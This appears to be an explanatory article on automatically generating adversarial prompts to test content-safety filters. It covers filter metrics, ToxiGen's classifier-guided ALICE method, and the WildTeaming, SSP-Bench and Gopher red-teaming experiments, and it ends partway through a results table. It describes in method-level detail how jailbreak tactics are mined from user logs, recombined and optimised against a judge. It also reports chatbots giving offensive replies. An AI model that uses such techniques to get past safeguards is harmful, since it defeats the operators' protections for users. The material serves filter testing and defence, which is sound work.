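# Automated generation of adversarial prompts for testing content-safety filters

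## What content-safety filters do and how a test prompt exposes an error

Content-safety filters are classifiers that screen what people send to an AI system and what the system sends back. A filter labels a piece of text, or sometimes an image, as allowed or disallowed under a policy. Filters sometimes label disallowed content as allowed, or allowed content as disallowed. Their operators want to find these mistakes before anyone exploits them, so testers write prompts that a filter may mislabel and record how it labels them. In automated generation, a language model writes the prompts, often after a tester has shown it real examples of the kind of message wanted.

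Testing content-safety filters with adversarial prompts is a branch of red teaming, which Purpura, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025), in *Building Safe GenAI Applications*, define as proactively attacking or testing language models to identify their vulnerabilities. *Operationalizing a Threat Model for Red-Teaming Large Language Models (LLMs)* (2024) traces the term to US military simulations of the 1960s, which tried to anticipate threats from the Soviet Union.

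### Where a filter sits

A filter can be placed before the model, after it, or in both positions. In *A Different Approach to AI Safety*, François, Péran and colleagues (2025) describe input classifiers, which block messages that break the operator's policy or might lead the model to break it, and output classifiers, which check the model's output. In *Jailbreaking Attacks vs. Content Safety Filters*, Xin, Chen and colleagues (2025) write the full arrangement as Filter(LLM(Filter(P))), where P is the user's prompt. If the inner filter flags P, the model never receives it and the user gets a stock reply. Otherwise, the model answers, and the outer filter checks the answer before the user sees it.

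The model also refuses some requests itself. Developers train it to do this, so a refusal comes from the same weights as every other answer. A filter is a separate program that the operator can add, replace or remove without changing the model. Many chatbots respond to a blocked message with a standard apology, as François and colleagues point out, so a tester who sees only "I can't help with that" can't tell whether the model or the filter produced it.

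Much of the early testing left out filters. Xin and colleagues note that studies of jailbreaks (prompts written to get around a model's safety training) had reported high success rates against models without filters. When they added filters, nearly every technique they tried was detected by at least one of them, which suggests that the earlier figures overstated what an attacker could do to a deployed product. However, an operator who runs only one filter could miss techniques that another filter would catch.

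### From a score to a decision

Many filters first score a text, then block or allow it based on the score. OpenAI's moderation endpoint for developers returns a score between 0 and 1 for each of 13 categories, such as harassment or instructions for self-harm, and a yes-or-no flag. A higher score means more confidence that the text belongs in the category. The developer can set a threshold, the score above which the application blocks the text. Mozilla.ai's documentation page *openai moderation* describes a simple rule that rejects text if its highest category score exceeds the threshold or if OpenAI has flagged it. Lowering the threshold blocks more harmful text but also more harmless text.

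OpenAI tells developers to treat the scores as signals for their own policy, not as automatic blocking decisions. One reason is that an appropriate refusal can trigger a flag because it discusses the harmful content requested.

*Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) reviews 241 papers that use or study Perspective, a toxicity classifier from Google's subsidiary Jigsaw. It finds that Perspective's score does not correspond to the severity of a comment or to the share of annotators who would call it toxic. Jigsaw normalised the scores against a dataset in which half the comments were toxic, unlike real traffic. Researchers then chose a different threshold from study to study, often without explaining why.

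Thresholds can also become outdated when a filter's model changes. OpenAI warns that custom rules may need recalibration as it upgrades the underlying model. Jigsaw retrained Perspective without announcing every change, and Hartmann and colleagues cite a case in which rescoring the same widely used collection labelled 49% fewer prompts toxic. A finding that a filter missed a prompt therefore applies only to the version and threshold tested.

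### Kinds of filter

Moderation services are the oldest of the main kinds of filter. A developer sends text to a company's server and gets back scores for categories the company has fixed in advance. Perspective, OpenAI's endpoint and Microsoft's Azure Content Safety all work this way. Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* gives December 31, 2026 as Perspective's last day. *AprielGuard* (2025) argues that such services adapt poorly to a new policy and typically fail to distinguish risks that start with the user from those that start with the model.

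Guard models are language models trained to do the labelling. Operators can download many of them and run them in-house. They vary widely in what they label. According to *GuardReasoner-Omni* (2026), Meta's Llama Guard 3 sorts prompts and responses into safe and unsafe across 14 hazard categories, while Google's ShieldGemma covers four: sexually explicit content, dangerous content, hate speech and harassment. According to *ExpGuard* (2026), WildGuard detects malicious intent in the user's query, detects safety risks in the response, and checks whether the model refused.

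An operator can also skip the specialised training and give a general-purpose model the text and a written policy. *Paved with True Intents* (2026) includes an example prompt, which lists harm categories under four headings (privacy, misinformation, harmful language, malicious uses). The model must reason about the request before labelling it harmful or unharmful. To change the policy, the operator edits the list.

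These kinds are becoming less distinct. *Taxonomy-Adaptive Moderation Model with Robust Guardrails for Large Language Models* (2025) states as a drawback that guard models need retraining or relabelling to take on a new category, and presents one that generalises to categories it has not seen. *GLiGuard* (2026) presents a compact classifier that receives its category definitions as part of the input. When any of these filters lets a message through, a tester needs to know which policy it was applying.

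### Informational harm

All these kinds of filters address informational harm, meaning harm that lies in the content a system produces or passes on. Examples include hate speech, messages that encourage self-harm, false claims about where to vote, instructions for making a weapon, and a stranger's home address.

A filter that checks text can miss harm done by an action. François and colleagues describe an AI agent (a system that carries out tasks for its user) that books a hotel in an unsafe neighbourhood late at night. No sentence in that exchange would trigger a filter. The distinction between harmful text and harmful actions isn't perfectly clear, since instructions for a weapon cause harm only when somebody follows them, but the instructions are still text that a filter can detect and block.

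This is a working definition, and the term has no settled one. Kirk, Birhane and colleagues (2022), in *Handling and Presenting Harmful Text in NLP Research*, list "informational harms" alongside discrimination and toxicity, so their term apparently excludes hate speech. *Ethical and social risks of harm from Language Models* (2021) uses the similar phrase "information hazards" more narrowly, for leaking or inferring *true* sensitive information, so a false rumour would not count. *A Collaborative, Human-Centred Taxonomy of AI, Algorithmic, and Automation Harms* (2024) finds that existing lists of AI harms in general use inconsistent names and definitions.

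Better vocabulary would not fully settle what counts as harmful. Kirk and colleagues call harmful content an "open class", one that nobody can list in full because it keeps changing and depends on context. People also disagree about individual texts. Kirk and colleagues cite a study in which annotators who scored high on a scale of racist beliefs rated anti-Black language as less toxic than other annotators did. Some harms appear only across many texts, so a filter that reads one message at a time cannot detect them. *Characteristics of Harmful Text* (2022) gives the example of "he was a doctor", a sentence that is harmless on its own and becomes a problem only if a model makes nearly every doctor male.

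### Target, filter and judge

A hypothetical book club has a chatbot in its group chat to discuss detective novels. The club's one rule is that no message may reveal the murderer. A filter checks members' messages before they appear, as well as the chatbot's replies.

A test of this set-up has a target and a judge. The target is what the tester has chosen to test, which can be the chatbot, the filter, or the two together. The judge is the person or model that decides afterwards whether the test succeeded. Confusing these roles produces false findings about the filter, as a few exchanges show.

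A member asks, "What did you make of chapter 30?" and the chatbot names the murderer. The chatbot should not have revealed this. The filter correctly allowed the question but should have blocked the answer.

Another member writes, "So it was the gardener all along." The filter passes the message, and the chatbot changes the subject. A judge who reads only the chatbot's reply will record a success for safety, even though the filter missed a spoiler.

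Then the chatbot gets a novel's publication date wrong. This is a real fault, but the filter didn't cause it, because the club has no rule about dates.

Some cases like the publication date are serious. In *RealHarm*, Le Jeune, Liu and colleagues (2025) collected publicly reported failures of AI applications and found that misinformation was the most common hazard. None of the 13 categories at OpenAI's endpoint covers false claims or private data. An operator may need to know about a false medical claim that passes the endpoint, but the claim exposes a gap in the policy, which the classifier applied correctly.

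Xin and colleagues build the distinction into their scoring by counting a jailbreak as successful only if the prompt passes the input filter, the answer passes the output filter, and a separate judge finds that the answer meets the harmful goal. This is a sensible measure of the whole system, but a tester who wants to evaluate the filter alone has to look at its decision on each text.

Finding a filter's errors requires a true label for each text, and that label can't come from the filter, because a filter graded against its own labels scores 100%. Hartmann and colleagues document less direct versions of this problem. Researchers used Perspective to label data, to clean training text and then to grade the models trained on that text, which rewarded the models for sharing Perspective's errors. Even human labels are less useful when they follow the annotation scheme that produced the filter's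 training data, since agreement then shows only that the filter learned the scheme.

*WildTeaming at Scale* (2024) uses a cleaner procedure, in which human annotators decide whether the user's query is harmful before they see a response. They are told not to let the response affect that answer. Human and model judges also make errors, and these errors directly affect the count.

### Counting the errors

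With a true label for every message, the filter's decisions fall into four groups.

| Message in the book club | Gives away the murderer? | Filter's decision | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| "It was the gardener, and I never guessed." | Yes | Flags it | True positive |
| "I'll never trust a man with a wheelbarrow again." | Yes | Lets it through | False negative |
| "Who do you think did it? I'm on chapter 3." | No | Flags it | False positive |
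| "Is the meeting still on Tuesday?" | No | Lets it through | True negative |

Suppose the club tests 100 spoilers and 100 harmless messages, and the filter flags 80 of the spoilers and 10 of the harmless messages. *Recall* is the share of harmful messages that the filter flags, here 80 out of 100, or 0.80. *Precision* is the share of flagged messages that are harmful, here 80 out of 90, or about 0.89. *F1* combines the two as 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall), which gives about 0.84. It falls sharply if either precision or recall is low.

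Now the club raises the threshold. The filter flags 60 spoilers and only 2 harmless messages, so precision rises to 0.97 while recall falls to 0.60 and F1 to 0.74. Whether that is an improvement depends on how much the members hate spoilers compared with having their messages blocked. F1 doesn't account for this because it weights precision and recall equally.

Precision also depends on the mix of messages. If only one message in a hundred is a spoiler in ordinary use, then out of 10,000 messages the filter at the first threshold catches 80 of the 100 spoilers and wrongly flags 990 of the 9,900 harmless ones. Recall is unchanged, but precision falls from 0.89 to about 0.07.

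A red team that writes only harmful prompts can therefore measure only recall, because a false positive can't occur without harmless messages in the set. Xin and colleagues avoided this by pairing each of their 417 harmful prompts with a harmless one on the same topic. *A Chinese Dataset for Evaluating the Safeguards in Large Language Models* (2024), which tests chatbots rather than filters, includes harmless questions that contain alarming words, and found signs that some chatbots were too sensitive to those words. Filters seem to have the same problem. In a thread dated April 2026 on OpenAI's developer forum, a user reports that the word "elimination" in a mathematics query drew flags for self-harm and violence, though this is a single unconfirmed complaint.

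A single overall figure can hide large differences between categories. OpenAI's *Omni-moderation-2024-09-26 Information for developers* (2026) reports the area under the precision-recall curve, which summarises performance over all thresholds and reaches 1 for a perfect classifier. The area is 0.950 for sexual content, 0.673 for self-harm instructions and 0.637 for threatening harassment. Some of the difference may come from the test data, since this measure tends to be lower for rarer categories, but a tester could still reasonably start with the categories that score lowest.

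### Why language models came to write the tests

Purpura and colleagues describe human experts as extremely helpful and inventive, but human labour is expensive, which limits the number and variety of tests. Paying a crowd doesn't fully solve the problem, because crowd workers tend to fall back on templates and the extra prompts add little variety. In *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models*, Perez, Huang and colleagues (2022) also gave the cost of hand-written tests as their reason for having one language model write test questions for another.

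The simplest way to get such prompts is *few-shot prompting*, in which the tester gives a language model, the generator, a few examples in its prompt and asks for more of the same kind. The generator picks up the pattern from the examples without retraining, and because it samples its words with some randomness, the same request yields different prompts each time. The book club might paste in five spoilers that members really posted, including the wheelbarrow remark, and ask for fifty more like them. The generator may learn from the wheelbarrow remark that a spoiler can work by hinting, whereas a request for "messages that reveal the murderer" without examples might never produce such hints.

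The choice of examples matters because five spoilers about gardeners will probably produce many more messages about gardeners. The request also doesn't supply the true label for each message. Some of the fifty will be too vague to give anything away, and if the club counts them all as spoilers, it will record misses where the filter was right. Someone still has to read the messages, or trust another model to do it.

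## Test prompts built from real-world examples

Generating new test prompts from real examples is only one step in building a test set. Researchers also have to find and sort the examples, remove duplicates and check the labels, and a mistake at any of these steps ends up in the finished set.

### The procedure step by step

Testers start by collecting real examples from places where the harm has already happened, such as forums, chat logs and news reports. The collection supplies wording and ideas that a tester might not invent, but it also limits the test prompts built from it. Testers can narrow the collection without noticing if they search with an existing filter, because they never see the harmful text that the filter misses.

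Next they remove broken text and personal details from the examples, then group the rest by type of harm and by target so that they can later request equal numbers for each group. One sorting error can affect many prompts. If a set of twenty "hateful" sentences includes one that quotes a bigot to criticise him, and each prompt shows five sentences drawn at random, that sentence will appear in about a quarter of the prompts.

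Drawing a few examples at random for each prompt, instead of always showing the same ones, varies the output. Twenty sentences give 15,504 different sets of five, and fifty give more than two million. These counts overstate the variety a little, because all the sets reuse the same twenty or fifty sentences.

The generator then writes many new prompts from the seed examples. It may copy a seed with only a word or two changed, which adds nothing to the test. It may also write something milder than the tester asked for, because developers train most chat models to avoid harmful text. *Do Social Patterns Hold in Synthetic Data?* (2026) compares generated cyberbullying conversations with authentic ones and reports several cases where the bullying was weak or missing. Human evaluators found bullying in 66.7% of conversations. The distortions differed between models, so switching generators may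 change how the text is softened.

*Lessons learned from generation of toxic texts with LLMs* (2025) trained models to rewrite toxic text politely. Every model trained on generated toxic text did worse than the one trained on human-written text, mainly because the generators kept repeating a small set of insults. *Synthetic Data Generation Using Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, says that generated text also tends to have fewer typos and less slang than real posts, and it recommends keeping a core of real examples. A filter that catches cleanly written insults could still miss the misspelled ones in real posts.

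After generation, testers remove duplicates. They usually convert each text into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and compare embeddings by cosine similarity, which is close to 1 for texts with nearly the same meaning. Discarding only pairs above 0.95 leaves many paraphrases in the set. Lowering the cut-off to 0.7 removes more of them but may also remove pairs that are very useful for testing a filter, in which changing one word makes a harmful sentence harmless.

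Finally, people check the labels, because some outputs, like the book club's vaguer spoilers, do not fit their seeds' labels. Human readers catch many of these cases, but they are slow, disagree with one another, and usually check only a sample of a large set.

### How ToxiGen grew its seeds

*ToxiGen* (Hartvigsen, Gabriel and colleagues, 2022) used this procedure on an unusually large scale and documented it well. GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, wrote 274,186 statements about 13 minority groups, half of them toxic and half benign.

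ToxiGen is meant to correct two opposite errors. Classifiers of the time often flagged harmless sentences that mentioned a minority, and often missed insults that contained no swearwords. Both errors came partly from the training data. In one earlier dataset, more than 93% of the mentions of Jewish people were toxic, so a classifier could do well by treating any mention as a sign of toxicity. To prevent this, ToxiGen includes similar numbers of toxic and benign statements for every group. It also concentrates on implicit toxicity, which keyword searches rarely find. A word-list check found no profanity or slurs in 98.2% of its statements.

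The toxic seeds came from hate forums and Reddit, and the benign ones from blog posts and news articles. Hartvigsen and colleagues could not find enough of either, so they showed GPT-3 some examples, read through many of its responses, added the best ones to the set and repeated the process until they had 20 to 50 sentences per group. They did this separately for toxic and benign sentences, which gave them 26 sets. This is a sensible way to stretch scarce material, but it means that GPT-3 wrote some of the examples behind the dataset.

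Each prompt was a list of five sentences drawn at random from one set, followed by an empty item that GPT-3 filled in.

*PersonaHate* (2026) infers from real hateful posts what sort of person wrote them, then has a model write as that sort of person. The rationale is that much of the hate speech on real platforms comes from users with lasting hateful attitudes and habits of speech. A generator that works from a description of a speaker has less text to copy, but also less of the original wording to draw on.

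### ALICE: putting a classifier inside the generator

ToxiGen's basic procedure does not steer GPT-3 towards sentences that a filter would mislabel, so Hartvigsen and colleagues added a method called ALICE to do this. ALICE uses a toxicity classifier while GPT-3 is generating each sentence.

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and gives every candidate for the next token a probability. ALICE uses beam search, a procedure that keeps several unfinished sentences, here ten, and goes on extending those with the best scores. It scores each candidate token with this formula:

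log p(w_{i+1} | w_{0:i}) ∝ λ_L · log p_LM(w_{i+1} | w_{0:i}) + λ_C · log p_CLF(w_{0:i+1})

Here w_{0:i} is the text so far, w_{i+1} is the candidate token, and p_LM is the language model's probability for that token. The term p_CLF is the classifier's probability for the tester's target label after the candidate is added to the text. The weights λ_L and λ_C control how much each term counts, and Hartvigsen and colleagues set both to 0.5.

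Suppose the tester's target label is "benign", and GPT-3 gives one candidate token a probability of 0.4 and another 0.2. The classifier gives the sentence a 10% probability of being benign with the first token and 60% with the second. Averaging the natural logarithms of the two probabilities gives the first token a score of about −1.61 and the second about −1.06, so the search ranks the second higher, although GPT-3 alone would have ranked the first higher. Including GPT-3's probability keeps the sentence readable, because a very improbable word can rank first only if the classifier's probability is much higher with it than with the alternatives.

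ALICE has two settings. To look for false negatives, the testers give GPT-3 toxic examples and maximise the classifier's probability of "benign". If the resulting sentence is still toxic, the classifier has probably missed it. To look for false positives, they give GPT-3 benign examples and maximise the probability of "toxic".

ALICE's classifier was a version of HateBERT, a model trained to detect abusive language. ALICE also barred most tokens that appeared in the prompt, to prevent GPT-3 from copying its seeds. The method needs the classifier's probability at every step, which a filter that returns only "allowed" or "blocked" does not provide. It also needs the generator's token probabilities. OpenAI limited access to those, so the search covered only the 100 most likely tokens. ALICE generated 14,174 of ToxiGen's statements, about 5%. The other 260,012 came from ordinary top-k sampling,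 which picks each token at random from the few most probable ones.

In its false-negative setting, ALICE can most easily get a benign rating from the classifier by writing a benign sentence. So only human labels can show whether it has found an error in the classifier or merely softened the text.

### What the annotators found

Hartvigsen and colleagues set aside 792 statements as a test set. No test statement had a cosine similarity above 0.7 to any training statement. Three crowd workers rated each one for harmfulness from 1 to 5, once assuming an AI system had written it and once assuming a person had. A statement counted as toxic if the higher rating was above 3. All three workers agreed on 55% of the statements, and at least two agreed on 93%.

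For 90.5% of the statements, a majority of the workers thought the author was human. This is good evidence that the text was fluent but weaker evidence that it was realistic, because the workers judged whether a person could have written each statement, not whether anyone on a hate forum would.

The labels were less successful. ToxiGen labels each statement by its prompt, so anything that GPT-3 wrote after toxic examples counts as toxic. Hartvigsen and colleagues had people rate a further 8,960 statements drawn at random. The raters judged only 57.9% of the ordinary statements from toxic prompts to be toxic, and 90.0% of those from benign prompts to be non-toxic. A filter that matched the raters' judgements on every statement would therefore appear to miss 42% of the "toxic" ones if a tester graded it by the prompt labels. The dataset's documentation describes these labels as "slightly noisy",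 which seems to understate the error in the toxic half. The paper's abstract reports that 94.5% of toxic examples were labelled as hate speech, but this figure appears to describe statements that the raters had already judged toxic.

The workers also made mistakes, such as rating as harmless a statement warmly thanking a group called MGTOW, probably because they did not recognise it as a misogynistic movement. *ModelCitizens* (2025) later had people inside and outside the targeted groups relabel 2,520 ToxiGen posts, since the original annotation did not record whether annotators belonged to the group in question. It also had GPT-4o invent comments before and after each post, because ToxiGen's single sentences have no surrounding conversation, which can change how a reader takes a remark.

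### Did ALICE find real errors?

To compare ALICE with ordinary sampling, Hartvigsen and colleagues picked 125 prompts, 62 toxic and 63 benign, and used each method to generate one statement from each prompt. The larger sample of 8,960 statements allows a second comparison, though the statements generated by the two methods did not come from the same prompts.

| Human rating or HateBERT result | Ordinary, matched prompts | ALICE, matched prompts | Ordinary, larger sample | ALICE, larger sample |
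|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toxic prompt gave toxic text | 67.7% | 40.3% | 57.9% | 66.9% |
| Benign prompt gave non-toxic text | 95.2% | 92.1% | 90.0% | 93.2% |
| HateBERT mislabelled the text | 16.8% | 26.4% | 26.9% of toxic, 11.4% of non-toxic | 59.0% of toxic, 15.5% of non-toxic |

HateBERT made more errors on ALICE text in both comparisons. The matched comparison found 33 errors against 21, which would be weak evidence alone, but the larger sample also found more errors on ALICE text, with a much bigger gap for toxic text.

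The two comparisons give different results on softening. With matched prompts, ALICE text from toxic prompts had an average harm rating of 2.97, against 3.75 for ordinary text, and less than half of it was toxic. In the larger sample, ALICE text was slightly more likely to be toxic than ordinary text. The matched comparison is fairer because the prompts are identical, but it uses only 62 toxic prompts. The larger sample has thousands of statements, but differences between the prompts could explain part of its result. Testers who use this kind of method should assume that softening can happen and have people read whatever the filter let through.

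Both comparisons tested HateBERT, the classifier that had steered the writing. Hartvigsen and colleagues also tested a second classifier, ToxDectRoBERTa, and measured both with AUC, which is 1 for a perfect classifier and about 0.5 for guessing. HateBERT scored 0.72 on the ordinary part of the test set and 0.44 on the ALICE part, while ToxDectRoBERTa scored 0.65 and 0.59. The paper names only HateBERT as the classifier used to build the dataset, so most of ALICE's extra difficulty seems to be specific to the classifier used during generation. An operator who wants to find the weaknesses of one filter would probably have to use that filter when generating the prompts.

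Classifiers' errors on generated text have something in common with their errors on human-written text. Training HateBERT on ToxiGen's generated text raised its AUC on three human-written datasets, from 0.60 to 0.71, from 0.60 to 0.67 and from 0.47 to 0.66. The poor results in *Lessons learned from generation of toxic texts with LLMs* are consistent with this, because that study replaced human-written training data with generated text, whereas ToxiGen was added to the training of a classifier that had already been trained.

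Researchers still use ToxiGen to test newer systems. *Guarding the Meaning* (2025) paraphrased ToxiGen responses to measure how often guard models, including Llama Guard 3, changed their verdicts when only the wording changed. In *Measuring and Mitigating Toxicity in Large Language Models*, Surana, Rathod and Kurra Satishkumar (2026) gave ToxiGen prompts to GPT-2 Small while using a method that steers the model away from toxic words. They report that 98.5% of the outputs were safe, compared with 100% on a test of explicit toxicity. But they scored the outputs with Perspective, and Hartvigsen and colleagues had published examples of ToxiGen statements that Perspective mislabels, so some hateful outputs may have been counted as safe.

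### Incident reports as seeds

ToxiGen uses harmful content from the real world. A hateful post gives the generator an example of what a filter should catch, but it doesn't show how a person would ask a chatbot to write such a post, or reword the request after a refusal. Some testers therefore collect the wording of attacks that users have made. Testing a filter that screens users' requests requires both kinds of material, because the filter can miss a harm it doesn't recognise or a familiar harm in unusual wording.

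Incident reports also supply content for test prompts. *SSP-Bench* (Deniz, Boshmaf and Khalil, 2026) generates new prompts each time someone runs the benchmark, and draws on the AIAAIC repository, a public collection of incidents and controversies involving AI and automated systems. In one incident shown in the paper, someone used faked audio of a chief executive to get a British energy firm to transfer $243,000. The benchmark tests whether chatbots refuse harmful requests, but an operator could submit the same prompts to a filter.

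The generator receives a category of harm, such as impersonation, along with a few prompts from earlier red-team collections and a few incident reports. It must write new requests in the same category, each one to three sentences long, without copying these sources. Automatic checks then remove anything off-topic or of poor quality, and three small chatbots answer the rest. Prompts that all three or none refuse are of little use for comparing models, so the results guide the next round of writing. After eight rounds and the removal of near-duplicates, Deniz and colleagues had 4,656 candidates, from which they selected 1,768. Of these, 830 drew directly on the incidents and 938 were variants the system made by rewording or reframing.

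Deniz and colleagues present the incident repository as a source of labels that doesn't depend on the models under test. External sources work better for this purpose in other parts of their benchmark. If a generator writes a factual question from a Wikipedia passage, the passage contains the right answer. An incident report shows that a type of harm is real, but it doesn't establish whether a model should refuse a new request that resembles the incident. Deniz and colleagues acknowledge in their appendix that safety prompts express intent and not verifiable facts, and they report a human check instead.

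Two people labelled 200 of the safety prompts as safe, unsafe or borderline and agreed on 93.5% of them. Most of their thirteen disagreements were over requests that had both legitimate and criminal uses, such as a phishing email for a security training course. Counting borderline prompts as ones a chatbot should refuse raised the agreement to 97.5%. The paper does not report how many of the 200 they found harmful.

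One prompt in the safety set asks for a comedy routine about wedding customs that teases "without offending". A chatbot can answer this harmlessly, and the benchmark gives it credit for doing so. A filter test that counted every prompt as harmful would mislabel this request.

The prompts separated the chatbots, and five widely used models that had scored at least 93% on older safety tests handled fewer than 70% of these prompts safely. These results don't show whether the incident reports made the difference, because Deniz and colleagues also selected prompts for being difficult and for dividing the models. Their ablations, which rerun the process with one part changed, vary the selection rule, the small chatbots and the judge, but not the source of the seeds.

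### Users' own phrasings as seeds

*WildTeaming at Scale* is the clearest example of collecting phrasings. It starts from two large public sets of conversations between ordinary users and chatbots. Some of these users tried to get around the chatbot's refusals without being asked to test it, and their attempts varied in style, format, genre and claimed context.

The researchers narrowed the logs to about 16,850 attack prompts. They read about 200 of these and defined 35 tactics by hand. GPT-4 then separated the plain request in every prompt in the collection from the tactics around it, and proposed new tactics where the existing definitions did not fit. This produced 105,438 instances of tactics. The researchers grouped those whose definitions had similar embeddings into 5,688 clusters.

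To write a new test prompt, the system takes a plain harmful request, picks several tactics at random and has a language model use them to rewrite the request. Two small classifiers then discard rewrites that have drifted off-topic or lost their harmful intent, which addresses the softening problem. Because the request and the tactics are separate, a tester can combine any harmful request with any tactic, including combinations no user has tried.

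The benefit was a greater variety of attacks. *WildTeaming at Scale* reports at least one successful attack on GPT-4 for 79.9% of the harmful requests, almost the same as the 78.6% for PAIR, a method in which one model keeps revising its attack on another. The researchers also measured how often each method could find one, two, three, four or five clearly different attacks within thirty attempts. Averaged over those five goals, the success rate was 60.1% for WildTeaming and 44.9% for PAIR. Five different weaknesses are more useful to an operator repairing a system than five versions of one. The tests targeted chatbots without a separate filter, so they do not measure how many of the attacks a filter would catch.

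Its comparison of the number of distinct tactics is less convincing. The researchers count 5,688 in the chat logs and 162 in a sample of PAIR's attacks, but the logs supplied 16,854 prompts and PAIR supplied 400. A much larger sample would contain more tactics in any case. The number of tactics per prompt is a fairer measure, and it shows a smaller gap, with 6.3 for the users and 4.6 for PAIR.

The way the seeds were selected also limits their use for testing filters. The researchers first kept conversations that OpenAI's moderation endpoint had flagged. They accepted a flag on either the user's message or the chatbot's reply, because the endpoint sometimes misses subtle requests. They then kept only prompts that drew a harmful answer from another chatbot, as judged by Llama Guard. This excluded attacks where the endpoint flagged neither the message nor the reply, and attacks whose harmful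 answers Llama Guard failed to recognise. Someone testing either filter would most want these attacks as seeds. The recombined tactics may still uncover some of them, but having people read a random sample of unflagged conversations would be a more direct way to find them.

*Adaptive Instruction Composition for Automated LLM Red-Teaming* (2026) raises a different objection, that WildTeaming combines its material at random and learns nothing from earlier successes. Other generators are more likely to select examples that have already succeeded.

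### Imitating prompts that people wrote to attack

In *Attack Prompt Generation for Red Teaming and Defending Large Language Models* (2023), Deng, Wang and colleagues collected effective human-written attack prompts from earlier research and public websites. They showed GPT-3.5 three complete prompts at a time, each with a short explanation of why it worked, and asked it to write and explain a new one. They then sent the new prompt to the target model. If a judge rated the harmfulness of the answer above 5 out of 10, they added the prompt to the examples for later rounds.

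This produced up to 1,600 prompts on eight topics, including fraud, suicide and terrorism. On GPT-3.5, answers to 240 selected prompts had an average harmfulness score of 8.70, compared with 5.41 for the 51 prompts they imitated, which researchers had written by hand. The gap was smaller on other targets, such as an older OpenAI model (7.18 against 6.35). The same version of GPT-3.5 wrote the prompts, judged the answers and served as one of the targets. The generated prompts, unlike the hand-written ones, had also been chosen for their high scores from that judge. They probably did work well, but part of their lead may come from this selection.

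If successful prompts are added to the seed examples, the generator may be imitating mostly its own output after a few rounds. A harmfulness score doesn't measure whether a prompt is new, so if one kind of attack scores well early, later prompts will resemble it, and the set will grow without covering many new weaknesses. ToxiGen's seed sets faced a similar risk, but people chose which sentences to add and could reject repetitive ones.

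### What real seeds buy, and what they cost

Real examples make a test harder to dismiss. If a filter misses a request modelled on a fraud that cost a company $243,000, its operator can't easily reply that nobody would try it. Real examples also include details that a general description of a harm leaves out, such as the stereotypes people repeat about a group, the excuses they give a chatbot, and the slang they use. Slang is one reason RabakBench, a benchmark for Singapore, starts from local online text. A tester who generates prompts from a written policy instead has to rely on the generator already knowing the slang.

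This advantage fades over time. Researchers were still testing systems in 2026 with ToxiGen, which is shaped by slang from forum posts collected before 2022. Published prompts can also end up in the training data of the systems they are supposed to test. Deniz and colleagues give this as one reason for generating new prompts on every run. Another is that average scores on some widely used safety tests had reached 97.5% or more, which makes it hard to tell models apart.

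New wording doesn't add new types of harm, however. An incident repository contains only events that people noticed and reported, and a chat log contains only attacks that users had thought of by the time it ended. A generator can combine these in ways that nobody has tried, as WildTeaming does, but a type of harm with no examples in the collection is unlikely to appear in the output. A good result on such a test is therefore much weaker evidence about new types of harm than about familiar ones.

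Using real-world examples also raises privacy concerns. Forum posts and chat logs come from people who did not volunteer for a red-team exercise, and a generator can repeat names or addresses it finds in them. Deniz and colleagues avoid this in the part of their benchmark that tests for leaks of personal data. They take legal and medical documents in which the personal details are already marked, replace those details with invented ones, and ask chatbots to summarise, rephrase or search the result. Because the testers know which details they inserted, they can count leaks with a simple text search. The search misses reformatted details, such as a telephone number with added dashes, so they also use a language model as a second judge. The same substitution would suit most seed collections, although it is harder to apply to a rumour about a real politician, where the name is part of the harm.

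Automated generation spares people from writing hateful text, but it can easily increase the amount that people have to read. Hartvigsen and colleagues used 51 crowd workers with experience of labelling toxic language, and gave them a strong warning and required signed consent before showing them any text. If three workers rated each statement in the larger sample, as in the test set, the average worker read more than 500 statements and answered up to nine questions about each.

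## Experiments with generators that learn from the target's responses

Some generators use the target's responses to earlier prompts to decide what to write next. ToxiGen's ordinary sampling and WildTeaming's random combinations don't use these responses, and ALICE uses a classifier while writing each sentence but carries nothing over to the next one. Learning from past responses usually raises the success rate, but it also tends to make the prompts more alike, because a generator rewarded only for success can do well by repeating what has worked. Most of these experiments also test a model without a filter, so they provide limited evidence about filters.

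### Half a million questions for one chatbot

Later experiments follow a design that Perez and colleagues at DeepMind used in 2022, in which a generator writes a prompt, the target answers it, and a judge scores the answer. Their target was a chatbot built on Gopher, a language model with 280 billion parameters, and they describe no filter around it. Gopher was also the generator. The judge was a much smaller version of Gopher, trained to estimate the probability that a reply was offensive. They counted a reply as offensive if that probability was 0.5 or above.

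The generator, Gopher, began without examples. Its prompt was a heading for a list of questions to ask someone, followed by the number 1, and Gopher continued the list. Perez and colleagues collected 500,000 different questions this way, many of them small talk about work, family and hobbies. The chatbot gave offensive replies to 18,444 of the questions (3.7%).

The judge rated only 2.3% of all the questions offensive, and about 84% of the offensive replies followed a harmless question. Only an output filter could have stopped the replies to harmless questions, because those questions contained nothing for an input filter to catch.

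Having so many failures made it easier to find their causes. Perez and colleagues sorted the 18,444 questions into 100 clusters and found that the chatbot often went along with questions that had a dubious premise, such as what it would steal if it could get away with it. They also traced a joke about dyslexic people to Gopher's training text, where it occurs 546 times.

### Turning failures into new questions

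Next, they used the questions as examples for few-shot prompting. Each prompt to the generator contained five of them, and the chance of drawing a particular question was proportional to

exp(r / T)

where r is the judge's score for the chatbot's reply and T is a "temperature" that the tester sets, here 0.1. A question whose reply scored 0.9 has a weight of e⁹, and one whose reply scored 0.1 has a weight of e¹. The first is therefore e⁸, or about 2,980, times as likely to become an example.

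If every offensive reply scored 0.9 and every other reply scored 0.1, the questions that drew offensive replies would supply about 99% of the examples, even though they make up only 3.7% of the pool. With T at 1, they would supply about 8%. Raising the temperature therefore shifts the examples from mostly past successes toward a random sample of the pool.

Perez and colleagues also trained the generator. In supervised learning, they adjusted Gopher's weights to make it more likely to write questions like those that had drawn offensive replies. In reinforcement learning, the generator wrote questions, received a reward of −log(1 − r) for each, where r is the judge's score, and became more likely to write questions that earned high rewards. The reward is 0.69 for a score of 0.5, 2.30 for 0.9 and 4.61 for 0.99, so it kept rising for scores well above the threshold. A penalty with weight α helped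 keep the generator close to the supervised model it had started as.

The table gives the results. Self-BLEU measures how many short word sequences a question shares with others in the set, so a higher figure means more repetition.

| Source of the questions | Offensive replies | Self-BLEU | Questions that were offensive |
|---|---|---|---|
| No examples | 3.7% | 42.3 | 2.3% |
| Few-shot, T = 0.1 | 7.7% | 44.3 | 7.1% |
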